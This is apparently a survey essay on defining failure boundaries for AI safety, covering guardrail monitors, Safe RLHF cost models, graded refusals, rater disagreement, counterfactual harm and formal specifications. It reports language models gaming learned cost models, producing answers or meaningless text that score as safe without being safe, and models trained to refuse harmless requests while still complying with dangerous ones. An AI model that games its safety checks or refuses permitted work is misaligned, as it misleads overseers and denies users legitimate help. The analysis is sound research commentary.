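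ReGuard was also used to protect three Llama models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate for each. A competing monitor was trained to predict only whether the next move would cause a crash, and it stopped the simulation when it predicted one. It had the fewest failures, but no more successes than the unprotected models. A real car also can't be paused in the middle of the road. Adding a recovery policy to this monitor barely helped, because its warnings came too late to recover.

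In another test, the guardrail could only give advice, and a second language model played the driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

### Eight shopping carts

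The shopping agent has to bring the total of a cart of up to ten items below $50 by removing at most five of them before checkout. A cart holding a $68.50 case of ginger ale has a margin of −18.50. If the score were the minimum margin over time, the agent would already have failed, whatever it removed afterwards. The task only requires the total to be below $50 at a fixed final time, checkout, so the test used the final total.

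ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five, and Llama-3.2-3B with four. These models have since been superseded, and a lead of two carts over the model that ReGuard was built from is weak evidence. The score also ignores whether the user still gets the things they wanted, so an agent can succeed by emptying a small cart.

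Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably signals failure, and that each guardrail covers one fixed definition of failure. A simulated shop can provide such a signal through the cart total, but no simulator can show what a reader will do with a chemistry answer.

### Offensive text as a failure set

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, define the failure boundary in terms of the text. Their state z is the list of numbers that represents the latest token at the model's 20th layer. They assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so each state leads to exactly one successor. Using z loses some information, but the full state would be the model's entire memory of the text so far, which grows with every token.

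The failure margin is

ℓ(z) = 0.5 − p

where p is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A probability of 0.9 gives a margin of −0.4, and one of 0.2 gives 0.3. The safety value then follows the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, but without the maximum over actions. A negative value therefore means that the model will produce offensive text if left alone, not that the text is unavoidable. A simpler version of the method predicts only the margin of the finished text.

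Karnik and Bansal trained these values on completions by five open models, from Qwen2-1.5B to gpt-oss-20b. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm. On Llama-2-7B, the first version caught 98.5% of the unsafe completions and passed 75.0% of the safe ones. The simpler version caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods were also tested; one flagged almost every completion and the other flagged almost none.

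These rates would still produce many false alarms, because most completions are safe. About 14% of Llama-2-7B's completions on BeaverTails were unsafe. If the first version's rates held there, it would flag about 354 of every 1,000 completions, 215 of them wrongly. The first warning does come early, between the 7th and 12th token on average, depending on the model.

When the value falls below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to z and keeps the one with the highest value. This made 54% to 85% of the previously offensive completions inoffensive, compared with 30% to 48% for the better of the two earlier methods on each model. It also made the text less coherent. For example, one steered answer included a request that readers imagine themselves in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

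The same classifier supplied the margin and judged the results, so a change that improved its score without making the text safer would have counted as a success. The classifier also measures only offensiveness. On UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions, it classified 0.4% to 4.1% of the unsteered completions as unsafe. Some of the rest may have been refusals or nonsense, but a politely worded answer to a dangerous request would also pass. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that other harms, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, need other classifiers.

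### A cost model with a fixed zero

An older approach trains the language model itself to avoid harmful text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. A single reward can conflate how helpful an answer is with how harmful it is, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful.

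In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, so −C serves as a failure margin.

Let A be the more harmful answer of a pair and B the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The cost model minimises the average over pairs of

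−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first term is the Bradley-Terry model. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary one that costs zero, as Li and colleagues did with recordings.

Suppose A is harmful with a cost of 2 and B is harmless with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but gives B a cost of 4 despite its harmless label, and the total rises to 4.07. The labels therefore determine where zero falls, and the rankings determine which of two harmful answers is treated as worse. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of an ordinary harmful-or-harmless classifier as the cost, training was much less effective at reducing harm.

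They then trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to maximise reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. They repeated the process three times with new answers and labels, and from the second round researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. None of the seven fixed cost weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier.

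Later methods mostly keep the separate reward and cost but use them differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme to models that also take images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test, on the grounds that the original method gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

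### When harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because a limit on every possible answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful. The paper calls this *safety compensation*.

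Limiting the average harm score can also make a model too cautious. An extremely safe answer to a harmless question lowers the average, which leaves room for a harmful answer elsewhere. The model can then refuse harmless requests and still comply with dangerous ones.

Peng and colleagues replace C with max{C, 0}, the one-sided margin with its sign reversed. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, and the harmless answer no longer offsets the harmful one. With a limit of zero on this average, the model passes only if no answer is harmful. Because the average is never below the limit, the multiplier can never fall, so they cap it.

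The change was tested on a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit didn't make the model safer, but training with the one-sided cost led to fewer unsafe answers. This is good evidence that safety compensation happens in practice. But the one-sided cost still enters training as an average, so a rare severe answer can have the same effect as many mild ones.

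Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with the range before training. They sort each model's answers by cost and compare answers of equal rank. The basic version adds up the improvements, ignores any ranks that got worse, and requires the average over all ranks to be at least 10. This example has four answers:

| Rank | Cost before | Cost after | Improvement |
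|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful | −5 | −30 | 25 |
| Second | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most harmful | 5 | 20 | −15 |

The counted improvements average 11.25, so the model passes even though its worst answer is now much worse. The plain average cost fell by only 7.5, so a rule requiring an average fall of 10 would have rejected the model. Ignoring the ranks that got worse can only help a model pass, so the basic version is no stricter than an ordinary limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on no rank getting worse, and that training usually comes close to this.

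A weighted version uses the conditional value at risk, which counts only the most harmful answers. It would reject the model in the example if it counted the worst quarter of answers. Consistent with this, the cost model rated 93% of answers safe with ordinary Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 97% with weight only on the worst answers, though this last version was somewhat less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged this version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a small difference given how much the results varied between training runs.

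Another option is to change the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that, for each prompt, raises the average reward of the worst fraction of possible answers. Because it treats each prompt separately, good answers to one prompt can't make up for bad answers to another.

### Refusals and graded severity

Blocking more harmful text usually means blocking more harmless text as well. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measure this tradeoff with a guardrail's false-safe and false-unsafe rates. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and argue that reducing the false-safe rate necessarily increases the false-unsafe rate or makes the output less useful. That holds for moving the threshold of a given classifier, but a better classifier can reduce both errors, as the separate encoder did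 in the maze with the ball.

Refusal training teaches a model to comply or refuse based on the request, which makes its decisions sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the more technical version and refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information.

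Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer. The reward is h × s, where h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 and s is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives count as helpful, so a model can earn reward without giving the user everything they asked for. The table uses invented scores for a request with both legitimate and harmful uses.

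| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The overview scores higher than either kind of refusal, as intended. But the minor violation scores higher than the overview, because the reward is a product, which lets greater helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. The reward also can't fall below zero, so dangerous instructions score only slightly lower than an unhelpful refusal, and a catastrophic answer scores the same as any other severe violation.

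The indifference-point calculation for driving rewards also applies here. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability q of being a severe violation, and is otherwise safe. Its expected reward is 1 − q, so it beats the overview whenever q is below 40%. This calculation describes the reward formula and doesn't show how often GPT-5 takes such risks.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, both since superseded by newer models. To isolate the effect of the training method, they also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In this controlled pair, grading the answer improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Overall, they report that the remaining violations were less severe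 and the answers more helpful.

Whether an answer is a failure depends on the request, so the failure set contains pairs of requests and answers. If a user says they want to blow up a building, for example, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it could give to someone else.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more useful by changing the model's internal states so that it explains the refusal and offers alternatives. The method keeps the existing refusal boundary, so the model still refuses harmless requests that fall on the wrong side of it.

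### Answers that fool the cost model

Training a model against a learned cost rewards answers that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 14% of test answers. Peng and colleagues rescale the reward and cost during training, partly because a language model can otherwise learn to produce meaningless text that scores well on both.

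Their results also allow a rough check for this kind of exploitation. The table gives the share of answers from versions of Alpaca-7B that the cost model and GPT-4 each rated safe.

| Training | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 20 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 39 |
| One-sided cost | 96.1% | 72.0% | 24 |

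The two judges mostly rated answers to different prompts, and the gap before training suggests that GPT-4's test was harder. The gap nearly doubled after Safe RLHF, which is consistent with the model learning to score well on the cost model without becoming as safe as its scores implied. The gap grew much less with the one-sided cost, although that training used the same cost model. This may be because the one-sided version doesn't reward lowering the cost of an already harmless answer, so training exploits the cost model's errors less.

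The usual defence is a penalty for drifting from the original model, which keeps answers closer to those the cost model learned from. Dai and colleagues also collected new labels in each round so that the cost model could learn from the language model's newer answers. Neither defence removes the errors, so the final test needs a judge that was not used in training.

A margin based on an outcome, such as a cart total, is harder to manipulate through wording because wording doesn't change the outcome. ReGuard's learned value still rated some unsafe cases as safe, but running the simulation was enough to expose these errors.

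## Harms without an agreed boundary

Deception, unfairness and loss of privacy have no set limit like the budget a user gives for a shopping cart, so it is unclear where the margin should be zero. Even people who agree that these are harms disagree about which sentences cause them.

An assistant might read Anna's private messages and answer the routine ones. Her colleague Ben has told her in a message that he is having treatment for depression. Another colleague, Carla, writes to ask why Ben missed a meeting. The assistant could give the true reason, invent another one, or tell Carla to ask Ben. A failure margin for this system has to be negative for the replies that wrong someone.

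### Whose labels set the zero

Such a margin usually comes from a panel of raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot answers cheerfully. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. In the table, the margin is 0.5 minus the share who said "unsafe", so it is negative when a majority said "unsafe".

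| Raters | Said "unsafe" | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 104 | 59% | −0.09 |
| Black (23 people) | 70% | −0.20 |
| White (25 people) | 36% | 0.14 |
| Generation X or older | 67% | −0.17 |
| Generation Z | 55% | −0.05 |
| Women | 61% | −0.11 |
| Men | 55% | −0.05 |

The conversation counts as a failure if Black raters label it and as acceptable if White raters do. Both groups are small, though the 34-point gap between them is about two and a half times its standard error. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

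Hiring more raters makes the result depend less on who happens to be picked. Five people drawn from this pool would produce a majority for "unsafe" about two times in three. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) uses 990 chatbot conversations, each rated by 40 people. Even with 40 ratings, any "unsafe" share between about 35% and 65% is compatible with an even split in the population sampled. A larger panel would narrow that range, but it can't settle who should be on it. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which describes a collection of such ratings, also leaves open how to tell sincere disagreement from careless rating or a badly designed task.

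The designer then has to combine the ratings. Suppose five people score two possible replies to Carla from −10 to 10, with negative scores for failures:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Majority | Most cautious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He's having some treatment" | 3, 2, 2, 1, −9 | −0.2 | acceptable | −9 |
| "He's been a bit low lately" | 8, 7, −1, −1, −2 | 2.2 | failure | −2 |

The first reply fails by the mean score and by the most cautious rater's score, but passes by majority vote. The second reply passes by the mean score, but fails by majority vote and by the most cautious rater's score.

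The mean also depends on how people use the scale. If the designer clips every score at −5 and 5, the first reply's mean rises to 0.6 and the reply becomes acceptable. A majority vote avoids this problem by ignoring how strongly anyone objects. Following the most cautious rater gives every rater a veto, including those who misread the question. If each of 40 raters independently objects to 2% of harmless replies by mistake, 55% of harmless replies will draw at least one objection.

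One answer is to keep the whole distribution of opinions and choose a limit openly. The margin is then θ minus the share of raters who object, where θ is the largest such share the designer will accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, similarly allows a distribution over specifications in place of a single one. With θ at 30%, the lynching conversation is a failure whichever group in the table supplies the labels. But the stricter limit only moves the disagreement to conversations where one group's objections fall just below 30% and another's just above.

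For Anna's assistant, the most important question is whether her colleague Ben objects to having his depression revealed, but a panel estimates how many strangers would object. Ben may have told the whole team already, or he may have told only Anna. The panel also needs something to rate, so someone must either show it private messages or make up examples that may not resemble them.

Another answer is an "unsure" band. The assistant sends a reply if the reply's margin is above some number b, withholds it if the margin is below −b, and asks a person if the margin is in between. The band should depend on how much raters disagree, not on how many say they are unsure. In the lynching example, only 8 of the 104 raters chose "unsure", although the others were deeply split.

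If the assistant sends doubtful cases to an outside reviewer, the reviewer reads about Ben's depression, which is the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. Anna can review the reply without any new disclosure because she has already read his message, but her patience is limited. If the band catches 5% of 200 messages a day, she gets ten questions a day and may start approving them unread.

### Harms with no common unit

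A designer can put height and tilt on a common scale by dividing each by a known range, but a lie or a broken confidence has no such range. If each harm has its own margin, defining the failure set doesn't require these ranges, because the choice of units doesn't change the sign of the smallest margin.

The trouble starts when every available option fails. Suppose "ask him" also gives something away, because Anna's assistant normally answers such questions and Carla will guess that there is something to hide. With invented margins, the choice looks like this:

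| Reply | Privacy | Honesty | Minimum | Minimum with privacy × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true reason | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −8 |
| Invents a conference | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Tells her to ask Ben | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

All three replies fail under both scalings. Under the original scaling, a filter that maximizes the minimum margin chooses the reply that tells Carla to ask Ben, but it chooses the lie when the privacy margin is multiplied by ten. The scaling therefore determines how lies are weighed against broken confidences, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

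Keeping the margins separate avoids the exchange rate but requires another way to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a *rulebook* for self-driving cars, a set of rules in which some take priority over others and each has its own scale. If honesty comes first, the assistant rejects the invented conference and then, on privacy, chooses "ask him" over the true reason. If privacy comes first, the assistant lies, because even a slight hint about Ben outweighs an outright falsehood. The designer can also leave the two rules unranked. The rulebook then doesn't settle this case, and Anna has to decide.

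Unfairness is also difficult to measure because it may not be visible in a single reply. Suppose the assistant reveals the reason for an absence in 10% of questions about women and 2% of questions about men. Each reply may look like an ordinary slip. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications can include *hyperproperties*, which are conditions on a collection of runs instead of one run. A margin for this condition might be 0.05 minus the difference between the two rates, which here gives −0.03. Computing it requires keeping running counts in the state and collecting enough data to estimate the rates. After 50 questions about each group, the expected counts are five disclosures and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

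### Harm compared with what would have happened

Even with agreed labels and units, two actions can lead to the same outcomes but do different amounts of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments with the same 80% survival rate for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%.

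| Treatment | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Drastic | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column counts patients who would have survived without treatment. Any margin that depends only on whether the patient survives is the same for both treatments, but doctors prefer the mild one.

Richens and colleagues therefore compare each outcome with what would have followed from a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is how good an outcome is for the person, then

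harm = average of max{ 0, U(outcome of the default) − U(actual outcome) }

With U equal to 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the drastic one. A decision-maker can then maximise U minus λ times the harm, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. Applying this method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole gave a dose that reduced expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's average benefit.

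They also prove that no ordinary objective, meaning the average of a score that depends on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, can reliably replace this comparison. The average of a failure margin is one such objective. The theorem assumes that no action is so attractive in itself that its worst outcome beats another action's best. Under that assumption, for every ordinary objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good for the person on average. Retraining after the change doesn't prevent this. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

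A designer can express harm as a margin by adding to the state the outcome that the default would have produced, much as a flag adds a record of the past. The margin then compares that outcome with the outcome of the action. No sensor can observe what would have happened under the default, so the designer needs a causal model to predict it, and outcome data alone can't determine that model.

Someone also has to choose the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. A doctor who follows the standard guidelines takes the default action, so the harm comes out as zero even if the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. They use a default level of well-being instead. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and the action, in contrast to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Not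 tipping a waiter then counts as harm in the United States, where the waiter can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe.

In one of their examples, a car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. Their definition counts this as harm if the default is that Bob is uninjured, but not as *strict* harm, because doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob objects that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the harm is strict. Whether the harm is strict therefore depends on which options the designer included in the model.

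Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes implies harm where there is none and is too hard to compute for most machine-learning models. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that computing it is intractable in general, but expect the models needed in practice to be small. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends their account from whether harm occurred to how much.

The two accounts can disagree about Anna's assistant. Suppose it tells Carla about the depression at 10:00, and Ben announces it to the whole team at 10:05. Under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, the reply does no harm if the default is no reply and only Carla's final knowledge counts, because she would have found out anyway. Under the approach of Beckers and colleagues, the reply can still count as the cause, because Ben's announcement told Carla nothing new. The reply was then a harm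 if the default is that Ben could expect his message to stay private, but not if the default is what he chose to reveal five minutes later.

At 10:00 the assistant can't know what Ben will do, so it estimates a probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann describes a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose office gossip gives Carla a 25% chance of learning about the depression against Ben's wishes if the assistant doesn't reply, and a vague answer would raise that to 30%. If the limit on the increase is 2 percentage points, the margin is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so the assistant may not send the answer. An absolute limit of 2% would be useless here, because the assistant would exceed it even by not replying.

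This margin handles uncertainty well, but it still needs definitions of harm and of doing nothing. Suppose Ben messages Anna late at night to ask for urgent help, and her assistant files the message as routine. If "doing nothing" means the assistant stays idle while Anna relies on it, the outcome is no worse than the default. If it means Anna has no assistant, she would have seen the message herself, and filing it was a serious harm. A single probability also treats a disclosure to Carla the same as one to Ben's insurer, unless the designer sets a separate limit for each.

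### What a program can decide

Even if everyone agreed on a rule, a program might be unable to enforce it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes a text. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

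They prove that if a language model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, a program can decide whether any text is forbidden by searching through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then checking the guard's verdict. The search must succeed because the model can produce every text.

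If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would turn it into a program that decides the policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden text therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The table classifies several kinds of rule.

| Rule | Exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Forbid texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
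| Forbid every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Forbid programs that would take a harmful action when run | No |
| The same, for programs with a known limit on running time | Yes, by running them |
| Forbid messages that would lead an idealised reader to a harmful action | No |
| Stop a listed action that a monitor can see and block | Yes |
| Stop the delivery of texts that an undecidable rule forbids | No |

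The idealised reader carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so the result isn't a theorem about human persuasion. The main theorem also doesn't apply directly to a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, but no general method can construct one from the length limit.

The theorem also sets no minimum average error. For any fixed distribution of texts, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. Again, no general method will find such a guard, and a low average error gives little protection against an attacker who picks the texts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), similarly answers an earlier argument from undecidability by pointing out that the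 impossibility of checking every program doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe.

These results favour narrow rules about actions over broad rules about meaning. Three rules for Anna's assistant illustrate the difference:

- *The assistant may not open Ben's messages while answering Carla.* A monitor can enforce this exactly. If the assistant has no other record of what Ben wrote, its reply can't reveal it. The gap is that the assistant may repeat gossip from someone else's messages, and it can't use Ben's message even to answer tactfully.
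- *Replies to Carla may not contain words from a list of medical terms.* A simple program can enforce this too, but "he's been a bit low lately" would pass, and a harmless reply about a medical conference would not.
- *Replies may not let Carla work out that Ben is ill.* This is closest to what Ben wants. The theorem doesn't prove that it is undecidable for a real Carla, but a program would need a model of what she already knows and how she reasons.

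The first two are proxies, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. If training rewards informative replies that avoid the listed words, the assistant may learn euphemisms. The rule about opening messages is more robust because the assistant can't get around it by changing its wording.

### The dispute over safety specifications

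Proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend heavily on getting such rules right. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system's guarantee to come from three components: a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification within the world model. (Their world model can be any mathematical description, not just a learned network.)

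"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places ways of writing specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, people judge safety by intuition, and at level 2, an AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as a car's distance from a wall. Level 4 combines formal logic with neural networks that represent hard-to-define concepts, much like a temporal-logic rule that contains a learned margin. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

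Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague word with disputed borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. One of their suggestions is to use AI systems to generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For Anna's assistant, such a system might produce "he's been a bit low lately", which the word list permits and the rule about Carla's inferences forbids. This would show Anna how the two specifications differ, but she would still have to choose between them.

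In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that this architecture only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Other critics doubt that any specification can capture safety in an open environment, where unforeseen things happen.

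*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. For other systems, it argues that designers don't need a complete definition. They can specify which states the system may enter and treat the task as a reach-avoid problem, or verify only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.

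The backup idea works better for a power grid than for a private message. Once Carla has read about the depression, no controller can make her forget it, so the last recoverable state is the one before the assistant sends the reply. The response to critics is more convincing in its argument that other safety methods also have a gap between intention and specification, and that an explicit specification at least lets people inspect it. Ben could read a rule about who may open his messages and object to it, which he couldn't do with the weights of a learned cost model.

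Work since then has mostly been in areas where the boundary is easier to agree on. The main programme is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes that it dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The programme turned to a broader toolkit for writing and checking proofs, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

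In May 2026, Ammann, the current director, set out the revised plan, which starts with cybersecurity. Its possible later applications include energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, but not chatbots. Tools of this kind might eventually prove that Anna's assistant never opens Ben's messages while answering Carla, but proving that its replies are discreet would first require a definition of discretion.

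As AI systems take over more of the proving, Ammann expects the specifications and their assumptions to become the part that people most need to check. The plan leaves open how to combine the risk attitudes of the people affected, and ARIA is funding six teams to work on this and related social questions. *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps for government to fill, beginning with "Define the harms and acceptable risks".
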